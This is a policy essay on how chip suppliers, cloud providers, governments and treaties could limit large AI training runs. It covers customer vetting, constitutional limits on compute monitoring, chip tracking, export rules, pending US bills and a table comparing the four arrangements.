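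Small customers are the easiest to drop, because they bring in little profit and an operator can lose its chip supply over a small customer as easily as over a large one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a university laboratory wants to rent $100,000 worth of computing time a year, of which the operator would keep $10,000 as profit. Checking the laboratory and its partners costs $5,000. The operator also sees a 1-in-1,000 chance that the project is a front for a restricted company, in which case it would lose its next chip shipment and $20 million with it. That is an expected loss of $20,000, so the operator would lose $15,000 a year on balance and refuses the laboratory. A customer that brings in $5 million of profit would be worth keeping even at 100 times the risk.

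A threshold can spare small users such as universities. The US rule applies to rentals above roughly 760 H100s, which should spare nearly every university. The 16-H100 limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would spare far fewer. But a threshold doesn't help if the supplier stops shipping to the whole country.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that better checks would reduce overblocking. If suppliers could track chips, the United States could allow sales to trusted buyers in risky places instead of having to choose between blocking whole regions and tolerating smuggling. The fund is campaigning for mandatory tracking, but Nvidia's behavior fits its argument. Nvidia announced its tracking requirement for neoclouds four days after the press reported the halt, perhaps partly to win back those sales.

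### Gatekeepers that compete with their customers

Checking customers takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. If a compliance program costs $3 million a year regardless of the operator's size, it takes 10 percent of revenue from a neocloud that earns $30 million and 0.01 percent from a cloud provider that earns $30 billion.

The November rule adds an advantage for American companies. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes a two-tier market, with strict licensing for Singaporean and other non-American operators and exemptions for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Analysts at the brokerage CGS International expect the large American clouds to benefit, according to The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*. SemiAnalysis pointed out that the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has now formally rescinded, also eased access for a few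 trusted American clouds. Governments wrote both rules, but companies that wrote their own would also be tempted to set conditions that only large companies could meet.

A regulator might even welcome the result. By the estimates used earlier, a customer's chance of detection rises from 25 percent to 80 percent when they move from a neocloud to one of the four large clouds. Market concentration therefore raises coverage, which gives anyone who wants the regime to work a reason to overlook the harm to small competitors.

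The cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon also build their own models. Customer checks would require developers to tell these companies what they plan to train, how many chips they need and when. Even without this information, a provider that sees a customer's 50,000 chips run at full capacity for ten weeks and then stop can guess that a new model is coming. A provider could also delay a competitor's order by asking for more documents, and an outsider would have trouble telling this from ordinary caution. Anthropic rents computing power from Google and SpaceX, and both have models that compete with its own.

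A cloud company that abused this position would lose customers, and the largest developers already spread their work across several providers. This protects developers well when there is spare capacity, but in a shortage they may be unable to find another provider.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would give one company two control points. Hugging Face runs the main site where developers publish and download open models. Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying the company, for $12.93 billion according to The Next Web, and promised to keep it open. Nvidia already decides who gets most of the world's AI chips, and the purchase would also let it decide which models stay on the site. The developer of a model tuned for AMD's chips would depend on AMD's main competitor to distribute it. Hugging Face's download records could also show Nvidia early on which models were gaining users.

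Having one owner for chips and model hosting could be convenient for a safety regime, because Nvidia could take down a dangerous model and refuse chips to the company that made it. But hosting is the weaker control point, because anyone who has downloaded a model can upload it elsewhere. A removal would do little to stop determined users, yet a small developer whose model Nvidia removed by mistake could lose most of its audience. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep its promise, since people need chips to run open models.

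### What may a cloud provider look at?

In *Compute Monitoring* (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, 2025), Lu asks how far the US Constitution would let the government make cloud providers collect information about their customers' work. Lu considers the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and the First, which protects free speech.

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so a company can search its customers' files unless it is effectively acting for the government. Federal law requires platforms to report child sexual abuse images they find, but does not require them to search for any. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court therefore held that Google did not become a government agent by scanning files. Lu thinks the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on foreign customers would not have made cloud providers government agents either, because it required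 them to report only training runs they knew about. If a law made them inspect training data, courts might well treat them as agents. The large cloud providers don't appear to inspect it now, so they would struggle to claim that they were doing so for their own business reasons.

The customer must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. In 1979, in *Smith v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court held that callers have none in the numbers they dial, because the phone company records them for its own purposes. Callers do have one in the contents of a call. Lu compares payment details, usage logs and the amount of compute purchased to dialed numbers, and encrypted data to the contents of a call.

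Her second step is easier to dispute. Some commentators compare encryption to locking a container, which courts have treated as a sign that the owner expects privacy. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encrypting a message is more like translating it, which the Fourth Amendment has never protected. Others reply that anyone can learn a language but nobody can guess a modern encryption key. Lu agrees with them and points out that the Supreme Court has since protected cell phone contents and location records, partly because they reveal so much about a person.

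The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts generally allow it to make companies disclose plain, uncontroversial facts. But a judgment that a customer's model might be useful for cyberattacks isn't a plain fact, and Lu expects courts to be stricter with a law that required companies to disclose such judgments. She thinks an order to write decryption tools would probably be unconstitutional, because courts have treated some computer code as speech and the order would force a cloud provider to contradict its own privacy promises. Apple fought a similar demand in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a shooter's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, and the court never settled the question.

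| What the government demands | Fourth Amendment, on Lu's analysis | First Amendment, on Lu's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, amount and dates of compute use | Probably no protection | Probably allowed |
| An opinion on whether a model could be used maliciously | Depends on what the provider must inspect | Courts may apply a stricter test |
| Encrypted code or training data | Probably protected | Compelled decryption tools are probably unconstitutional |

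No court seems to have ruled on this argument in a case about compute monitoring, and courts disagree about related questions. One held that a Microsoft customer had consented to searches of his online folders by accepting the terms of service. Another held that an email provider's right to access messages did not end its customers' expectation of privacy.

Lu's analysis implies that a voluntary, purely private regime could be more intrusive than one the US government could lawfully order. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft decided on their own to inspect customers' training data, the Fourth Amendment would mostly not apply. Customers would have to rely on their contracts, encryption and the threat to leave.

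The obvious answer is to collect less data. Lu suggests on-chip mechanisms that would report only how much compute a customer used and where, along with techniques that would let a regulator confirm compliance without seeing anything else. Under the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips, the seller would keep the location data and alert the authorities only if it found credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to the fund. Sites that keep their chips offline could use on-site inventories instead.

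Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds without such a law. It collects considerably more than location, including power use, and the fund itself mentions that power patterns could reveal when a customer is training a model. The fund argues that a location check adds little because customers already accept this kind of monitoring, but that argument is weaker now that the monitoring is compulsory for some of them.

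Lu concedes that compute rules will be less useful to regulators who receive less information. That would matter most for a ban on general agents, because the useful evidence is in the code and data that she thinks the Constitution probably protects.

### Kill switches, backdoors and buyers who leave

Some buyers fear that if a supplier can track a chip, it can also switch it off. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that its H20 chips could be tracked and disabled remotely, according to Fortune (2025). The US government had allowed H20 sales to China to resume only two weeks earlier. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors.

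American critics of the Chip Security Act have compared it to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read messages. The government dropped it after a backlash. The fund replies that location software could not read a customer's data or slow its work. It adds that the bill may not be interpreted as requiring a kill switch.

That is convincing as a description of a simple location check, but buyers have to trust future versions too. Fleet Intelligence is read-only today, yet an operator that needs Nvidia's next shipment would find it hard to refuse an update that does more. Buyers also have some reason to expect that someone will eventually ask for a remote off switch, because a regime against dangerous AI could use one to stop a forbidden training run in minutes.

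Buyers who lose trust may move to suppliers outside the regime. Diario TI reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that data centers in Southeast Asia supplied about 24 percent of China's AI computing capacity. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge expects Chinese developers such as DeepSeek to switch to Huawei's chips faster now that they are losing this capacity. If they do, neither Nvidia nor any American cloud company will be able to see or refuse that work.

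But Beijing was already promoting domestic chips before the rule, and according to the Financial Times report, China's leading AI laboratories still rely heavily on Nvidia for the early stages of training. The rule has probably sped up the shift to domestic chips, but SMIC's limited output will slow it. Other governments seem more interested in keeping access than in finding another supplier. Malaysia's second finance minister said his country would comply, and Singapore is asking Washington how its companies can qualify for trusted access.

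### Who hears an appeal?

A compute customer who is turned away by mistake has few places to complain. Under the November rule, the seller or the data center applies for a license, so a start-up dropped by its cloud provider has no application of its own to argue for. The rule also leaves operators uncertain. Legal 500 notes that it does not explain how BIS will judge applications, or what happens to a data center that applies in time but gets no license within the 90 days.

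Decisions made inside companies are even harder to challenge. Nvidia's chief executive was still publicly defending Megaspeed months after Nvidia had banned it. The ban may well have been justified, but a company banned by mistake could have trouble finding out why it was banned, or even that it was.

Mistakes could easily outnumber correct refusals. Suppose 10,000 customers rent large amounts of compute and 10 of them are planning forbidden training runs. If the checks catch 80 percent of those 10 and wrongly flag 2 percent of the others, cloud providers will refuse 8 customers who planned forbidden runs and about 200 who didn't, so roughly 96 percent of the refusals will be mistakes.

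Governments can also influence these decisions out of public view. BIS can send a company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on that company alone. On ChinaTalk, Chris McGuire described a private letter to Anthropic that restricted foreign access to one of its models. Some of the letter's details are still not public. A customer who lost access because of such a letter could not read it.

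Governments may be able to pressure suppliers without issuing an order. Nvidia depends on BIS for export licenses, and its ban on Megaspeed came soon after a government request for records. In 2024, in *NRA v. Vullo*, the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce companies into dropping a client to punish the client's speech. An AI developer that a supplier refused to serve might be able to use that ruling, but only if it could show that someone in government had pressured the supplier.

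Several safeguards would reduce these harms, though all of them have costs:

- Companies could publish their criteria, so that customers know in advance what they have to show. This also helps evaders, who can rent just under a published threshold.
- Refused customers could appeal to someone outside the company, with a deadline of a few weeks, because a start-up that waits a year for chips may not survive. In the meantime it could rent an amount too small to break the limit, which would soften a mistaken refusal without undoing a correct one.
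- Auditors could sample refusals as well as approvals. BIS has every reason to look for customers whom a supplier should have refused and very little reason to look for the opposite mistake.
- Cloud companies could keep customer files away from their sales staff and model developers, or leave them with an outside body. Customers would need an auditor to confirm that the separation was real.

The companies in a private coalition would probably choose and pay its appeal body and auditors. Customers the companies had refused to supply would have good reason to doubt that either was independent.

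## What do governments and treaties add that firms cannot?

A government already has courts and inspectors, while a private coalition would have to pay its own auditors and hear its own appeals. A government can also do several things that Nvidia or Amazon could never do by contract. Governments have mostly used these powers to keep chips from China, so there is only indirect evidence of how they would use them against dangerous AI in general.

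### Powers that only states have

The worst a supplier can do to a customer is stop selling to it, which does little to deter a shell company. American export law allows up to 20 years in prison for willful violations, so a sales manager who helps a customer hide its owner risks prison as well as dismissal.

Governments can also force people to hand over evidence. Nvidia could ask Megaspeed to show it the chips, but Indonesian police could search a Megaspeed subsidiary, and the Justice Department could subpoena Nvidia. Intelligence agencies find things that no customer questionnaire would reveal. Italian authorities stopped the ship BBC China, which was carrying centrifuge parts, after an intelligence tip, while the suppliers knew only about their own orders. Companies can read published blacklists but rarely see the intelligence behind them and can't easily tell when it is wrong.

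A state can combine records that competitors can't safely share. In the earlier example of a Chinese company that rented chips from five operators, BIS could demand all five customer lists and combine them, and the operators would face no antitrust claim for complying. The November rule is a small step toward this. According to WilmerHale, suppliers using the exemption for American buyers in the five high-risk countries must send BIS monthly reports with detailed product information.

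A law also protects companies that refuse business. If one of four cloud providers breaks a voluntary promise to refuse a customer, the other three lose sales and achieve little. If the law requires all four to refuse, none gains by defecting, and each can justify the lost sales to its shareholders. But China can still retaliate against a company for obeying an American law.

### Reaching companies abroad

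The United States regulates many foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule. American export law applies to certain items wherever they are, and this rule extends it to some items made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. A chip can therefore fall under American law even if a Taiwanese company made it in Taiwan for a Chinese buyer. This rule ended TSMC's supplies to Huawei.

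American inspectors can't enter a Taiwanese factory at will, so enforcing the rule depends on what the factory would lose by ignoring it. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* lists loss of American technology, fines and seizure of assets as possible penalties for a foreign toolmaker. ASML makes parts of its EUV light sources in San Diego, so it would struggle to build its best machines without American cooperation. This leverage shrinks as foreign companies find ways to do without American parts, and each use of the rule gives them another reason to do so.

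The second method is to restrict a whole country, as the November rule does by requiring licenses for four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil. The commerce secretary can add others. BIS threatens states that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the American export control system. It could also blacklist companies there or temporarily ban exports to them.

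These threats reach people whom Nvidia can't influence. Suppose Thai officials ignored a reseller that supplied Chinese customers. Nvidia could stop selling to Thai data centers, but that would matter to only a few companies. American import restrictions could hurt Thai makers of car parts and electronics, who would press their government to act. Within weeks of the rule, Malaysia promised to comply. The pressure resembles the Financial Action Task Force's grey list, except that the United States alone writes the rules, judges other countries, and exempts its own companies from some of the rules.

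### May BIS regulate rented computing power?

The dispute concerns a large amount of compute. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports that China could be renting about 670,000 H100-equivalents, which would increase its advanced AI compute by about 60 percent.

The 2018 Export Control Reform Act lets the president control the "export, re-export, and in-country transfer" of goods, software and technology, as Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) explains. Renting out remote access to a chip doesn't obviously fit any of these, so BIS long left it alone. The agency reasoned that a provider of computing capacity sends no "commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted by WilmerHale.

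BIS now regulates the chip that provides the service. Its legal authority over new shipments is fairly strong, because it has long used end-use controls, which make a license depend on what the buyer will do with an item. Its authority over chips already abroad is less clear. Suppose an operator in Malaysia installed 1,000 H100s for a local bank in 2025 and rents them to a company in Shenzhen in 2027 without moving them. BIS could reasonably argue that this is an in-country transfer, which the 2018 act defines as a change in an item's end use or end user within a country. An opponent would reply that the Malaysian operator still owns and runs the chips, so the end user hasn't changed.

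WilmerHale notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because BIS thought it needed new authority. WilmerHale adds that BIS didn't identify which prohibition a data center would break by continuing to serve an existing Chinese customer without a license after the 90-day transition.

The courts may not settle this question soon. The 2018 act exempts BIS from the usual judicial review of agency decisions, so a challenger would probably have to show that BIS had exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution. Most foreign operators also need Nvidia's next chips more than they need to win a lawsuit. The most likely test case would come from an operator that has all the chips it wants, ignores the rule, and contests the penalty.

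The Remote Access Security Act would add "remote access" to the activities that BIS may control. The House text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), covers a foreign person who uses an item over a network from another location, if the commerce secretary decides that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. It also covers negligent access, but keeps the higher standard of intent for criminal cases. BIS would still have to write the controls.

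The Senate text is narrower. It covers access by "foreign persons of concern", from countries such as China and Russia, through infrastructure-as-a-service, in which the customer rents bare machines. The difference is easiest to see with a company in Shenzhen that has three options:

- It rents 1,000 H100s and installs its own software. Both versions cover this.
- It uploads data to a managed service that runs the training for it. The IAPS brief reads the Senate version as leaving this out and recommends adding it.
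- It uses a finished American model through a website. The House version appears to cover this, which would let BIS control access to the models themselves.

BIS's private letter to Anthropic, which required licenses for foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, shows why the third option matters. The letter relied on controls meant for military and intelligence users, and the IAPS brief finds it unclear whether existing law covers someone who only uses a model over the internet.

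The House passed the bill in January 2026, after its foreign affairs committee approved it 51–0. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, and it will lapse if the Senate doesn't act before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Even if it passes, it will apply only to foreign users, so Congress would have to write a different law to cap training by an American developer in Virginia.

### Three bills in the defense package

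By December Congress had moved further on three other bills. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill already contained the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. On 4 December 2026 Eastland reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to keep them in the final package. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, so neither chamber had voted. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so this one is likely to become law.

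The AI Overwatch Act restricts chip sales to China and other countries of concern. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, describes the version that a House committee approved 42–2 in January. It had two tiers:

- For chips like the H200, the Commerce Department would notify Congress 30 days before approving a license, and Congress could block the sale by joint resolution, as it can with arms sales. The president could veto the resolution. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales, and none has ultimately stopped one.
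- For more powerful chips, such as the best of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, Commerce would have to refuse every license. The same ban would cover any chip first sold after 1 January 2026 that met the lower threshold, so a designer couldn't aim just below the higher one.

The bill has since changed, and accounts of the new version differ. Eastland reports that it bans Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues say it permanently bans selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Both say it now covers overseas data centers. If the bill becomes law, it should resolve some of the doubts about BIS's authority.

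The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* describes a 150-day deadline for allies to show progress toward matching American controls. After that, Commerce would apply the foreign direct product rule to their toolmakers. As introduced, the bill would also have cut off exports, servicing and technical support to every facility run by five Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei. Negotiators softened the servicing ban to require ASML to get American permission to maintain restricted machines, so Washington could still block repairs.

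CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* argues that the bill raises serious questions for European allies. The Dutch government would probably keep restricting ASML under a new American president if it agreed with the policy, but if it was acting to meet a deadline, it might stop as soon as the threat went away.

The Chip Security Act is the bill closest to Nvidia's new tracking requirement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Under the committee's text, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every advanced chip exported within a year of the bill's enactment. Sellers would have to report when a mechanism could no longer confirm that a chip had stayed out of prohibited countries. The mechanism could be location software or something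 as simple as a periodic inventory.

Rehman, who says she has no legal training, makes two good criticisms of the bill. The text doesn't require surprise inspections, so an operator might have time to borrow chips before a visit. The deadlines are also long. If the bill passes in December 2026, the basic requirement could start as late as December 2027, and any stronger mechanism might take about four years. The committee's text would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a register of where every exported chip is and who uses it. A safety regime would need that register more than almost anything else in the bill.

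All three bills aim to keep technology from China. None would stop an American company from training a dangerous system at home, and a company in an allied country would mostly face extra paperwork.

### Why states are unreliable partners

The AI Diffusion Rule is the clearest warning that a government can adopt a rule and never enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, to manage the spread of AI chips worldwide. The next administration soon abandoned it but left it in the regulations until November 2026, and BIS says it never enforced it. The replacement is stricter on low-volume orders, which under the old rule let a company export more than 24 million TPP (total processing performance) without a license.

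Policy on sales to China changed even faster. In April 2025 the administration announced a ban on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fall just under earlier limits. It reversed that decision in July, and in December it agreed to allow the much more powerful H200. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing H200 applications case by case instead of presuming denial. Khawam reports that the rule capped shipments at half of each chip's American sales, which still allowed nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents. The January version of the AI Overwatch Act would have canceled every license granted under that policy.

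David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips is better than pushing China to develop its own. This might also be better for a safety regime, because no American company can track Huawei's chips. Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS doubt the conditions attached to chip sales to China. They found "significant verification challenges", because a Chinese buyer could redirect chips once they were in the country.

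Governments can also protect a gatekeeper from scrutiny. Lau and colleagues summarize a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department followed proper procedure. The White House also helped Jensen Huang get his job back. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and have promised to investigate the company and the administration, so policy may soon swing again, toward tighter controls.

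BIS is also small for the job. Its budget was about $191 million in 2024, or 4 percent of the value of the Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed alone imported, and it had roughly a dozen officers stationed abroad. Its power to subpoena documents helps little if its staff don't have time to read them. In practice BIS depends on checks by Nvidia, TSMC and the data centers, so a government-run regime would have many of the same weaknesses as a private one.

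Controls can also drive customers away from the country that imposes them. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. According to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American rules. The op-ed, by a former congressman who voted for the 1998 measure, argues that the three chip bills would repeat the mistake. Khawam cites the same law as a precedent for Congress's power to restrict exports, which it can be even if it was a mistake.

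The satellite comparison fits some chokepoints better than others. Other countries could already build good satellites in 1998, but only ASML can make an EUV machine. The American components in that machine would be easier to replace than the machine itself. The op-ed also reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. It attributes the increase to American controls, though Beijing was promoting domestic chips anyway.

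### What a treaty adds

Treaties mainly add reciprocity. A cloud company has little reason to refuse a customer that its rival will accept, and governments have the same problem. An American president who paused AI development alone and let Chinese companies catch up would face the same complaint as a chief executive who gave up $1 billion in sales. If a treaty made both countries pause, neither would lose its place.

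Each side would need proof that the other had stopped. American officials can't inspect a data center in Inner Mongolia without China's consent. Chinese officials can't check whether Google applies a limit to its own laboratory, and they would be foolish to take Google's word for it. Inspection rights would address both problems.

Governments and treaties would also make the regime cover Chinese-made chips, whose numbers are growing quickly. A foundry like SMIC would have to report its output to inspectors, as TSMC would.

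A treaty would also have a better claim to legitimacy. BIS's rules openly serve American advantage, and Beijing has denounced the three bills as an attempt to turn trade and technology into weapons. If the United States said the same controls were now meant to prevent a global catastrophe, few Chinese officials would believe it, though they might if the controls also limited American firms such as OpenAI.

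International law may already provide a starting point. *From Compute to Coercion*, a conference paper, argues that where states have a duty to prevent harm to other states, they could partly fulfill it by regulating compute providers. This would let cautious governments act before a treaty exists. But the duty would require only reasonable care from each state, a standard too vague to enforce a training cap.

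*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a more formal system. Each state would regulate its own companies, and a new International AI Organization would set standards and certify the states whose regulation met them. Members would enforce the standards by refusing to import goods whose supply chains involved uncertified AI, and possibly by refusing to export AI chips to uncertified states. The proposal is modeled on civil aviation, where a UN agency audits how well each state oversees its airlines, and other states can restrict airlines from countries that fall short.

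If Malaysia joined and then failed to inspect its neoclouds, the organization could withdraw its certificate. Nvidia would then have to stop shipping there, which would give every Malaysian data center a reason to demand better inspections. Honest operators would suffer for their government's failure, as Firmus may have suffered from Nvidia's halt. The threat would work well against a country that imports its chips. It would be weaker against China, which makes some of its own, though a ban on Chinese goods would hurt China badly if members were willing to impose one. The threat would probably not work against the United States, because no one is in an obvious position to withhold Nvidia's chips from it.

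The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies less on each government's own regulators. Besides tracking chips and monitoring training, the parties would restrict research that could lead toward superintelligence. A party that suspected a hidden cluster could call for a challenge inspection. The draft also allows escalating measures against a state that breaks out, from trade restrictions to force against its hardware. No company could make such a threat, and many governments would hesitate to agree to it.

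Inspection is harder when the limit is lower. A cluster of 400 H100s could reach the draft's limit in three months while drawing roughly half a megawatt, no more than an ordinary factory might, so inspectors would rely mainly on sales records to find it. If those records missed 1 percent of the chips installed at the end of 2025, the missing chips could fill 500 such clusters. Breaking a limit a thousand times higher in the same time would take about 500 megawatts, which no state could easily hide.

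A treaty would also be slow. The United States can ratify one only if two-thirds of the senators present agree. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, so even a united party would need 11 Republicans if everyone voted. Governments spent more than a decade negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. By comparison, AI compute has been doubling every nine months. A president can make an agreement faster without the Senate, but the next president can abandon it as easily.

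### Comparing the four arrangements

The table scores each arrangement from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong) as a way to cap the size of training runs. The scores are rough judgments made on the assumption that the governments involved want the limit to work, which the record above gives reason to doubt.

By the earlier estimates, American companies owned about 78 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Foreign companies outside China owned most of the rest, and an American law could reach many of them through chip sales, for a total of up to 92 percent. If every operator matched the large clouds' 80 percent accuracy in its checks, coverage would be about 74 percent, compared with 57 percent for voluntary commitments by the four clouds and Nvidia. A treaty that added the chips Chinese companies hold legally would raise coverage by only about 4 points, to 78 percent, but the chips in China,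 including smuggled ones, could carry out more than 4,000 runs of 10^24 operations at once.

| Arrangement | Coverage | Detection | Penalties | Durability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments by firms | 3: about 57% | 2: customers can hide and split orders | 1: loss of supply | 1: firms can drop them at will | 5: weeks or months |
| One state's law | 4: up to about 74% | 3: subpoenas and intelligence, but few inspectors | 4: prison, fines, loss of American technology | 2: can change with each administration | 4: days for a BIS rule, much longer for a new statute |
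| Coalition of host states | 4: similar, with fewer ways around it | 4: shared records and local police | 4: several legal systems at once | 3: one government can't undo it alone | 3: months to years |
| Treaty that includes China | 5: about 78%, and growing Chinese output | 4: inspections on both sides, weaker for small clusters | 3: strong against small states, weak against great powers | 4: each side complies because the other does | 1: probably years |
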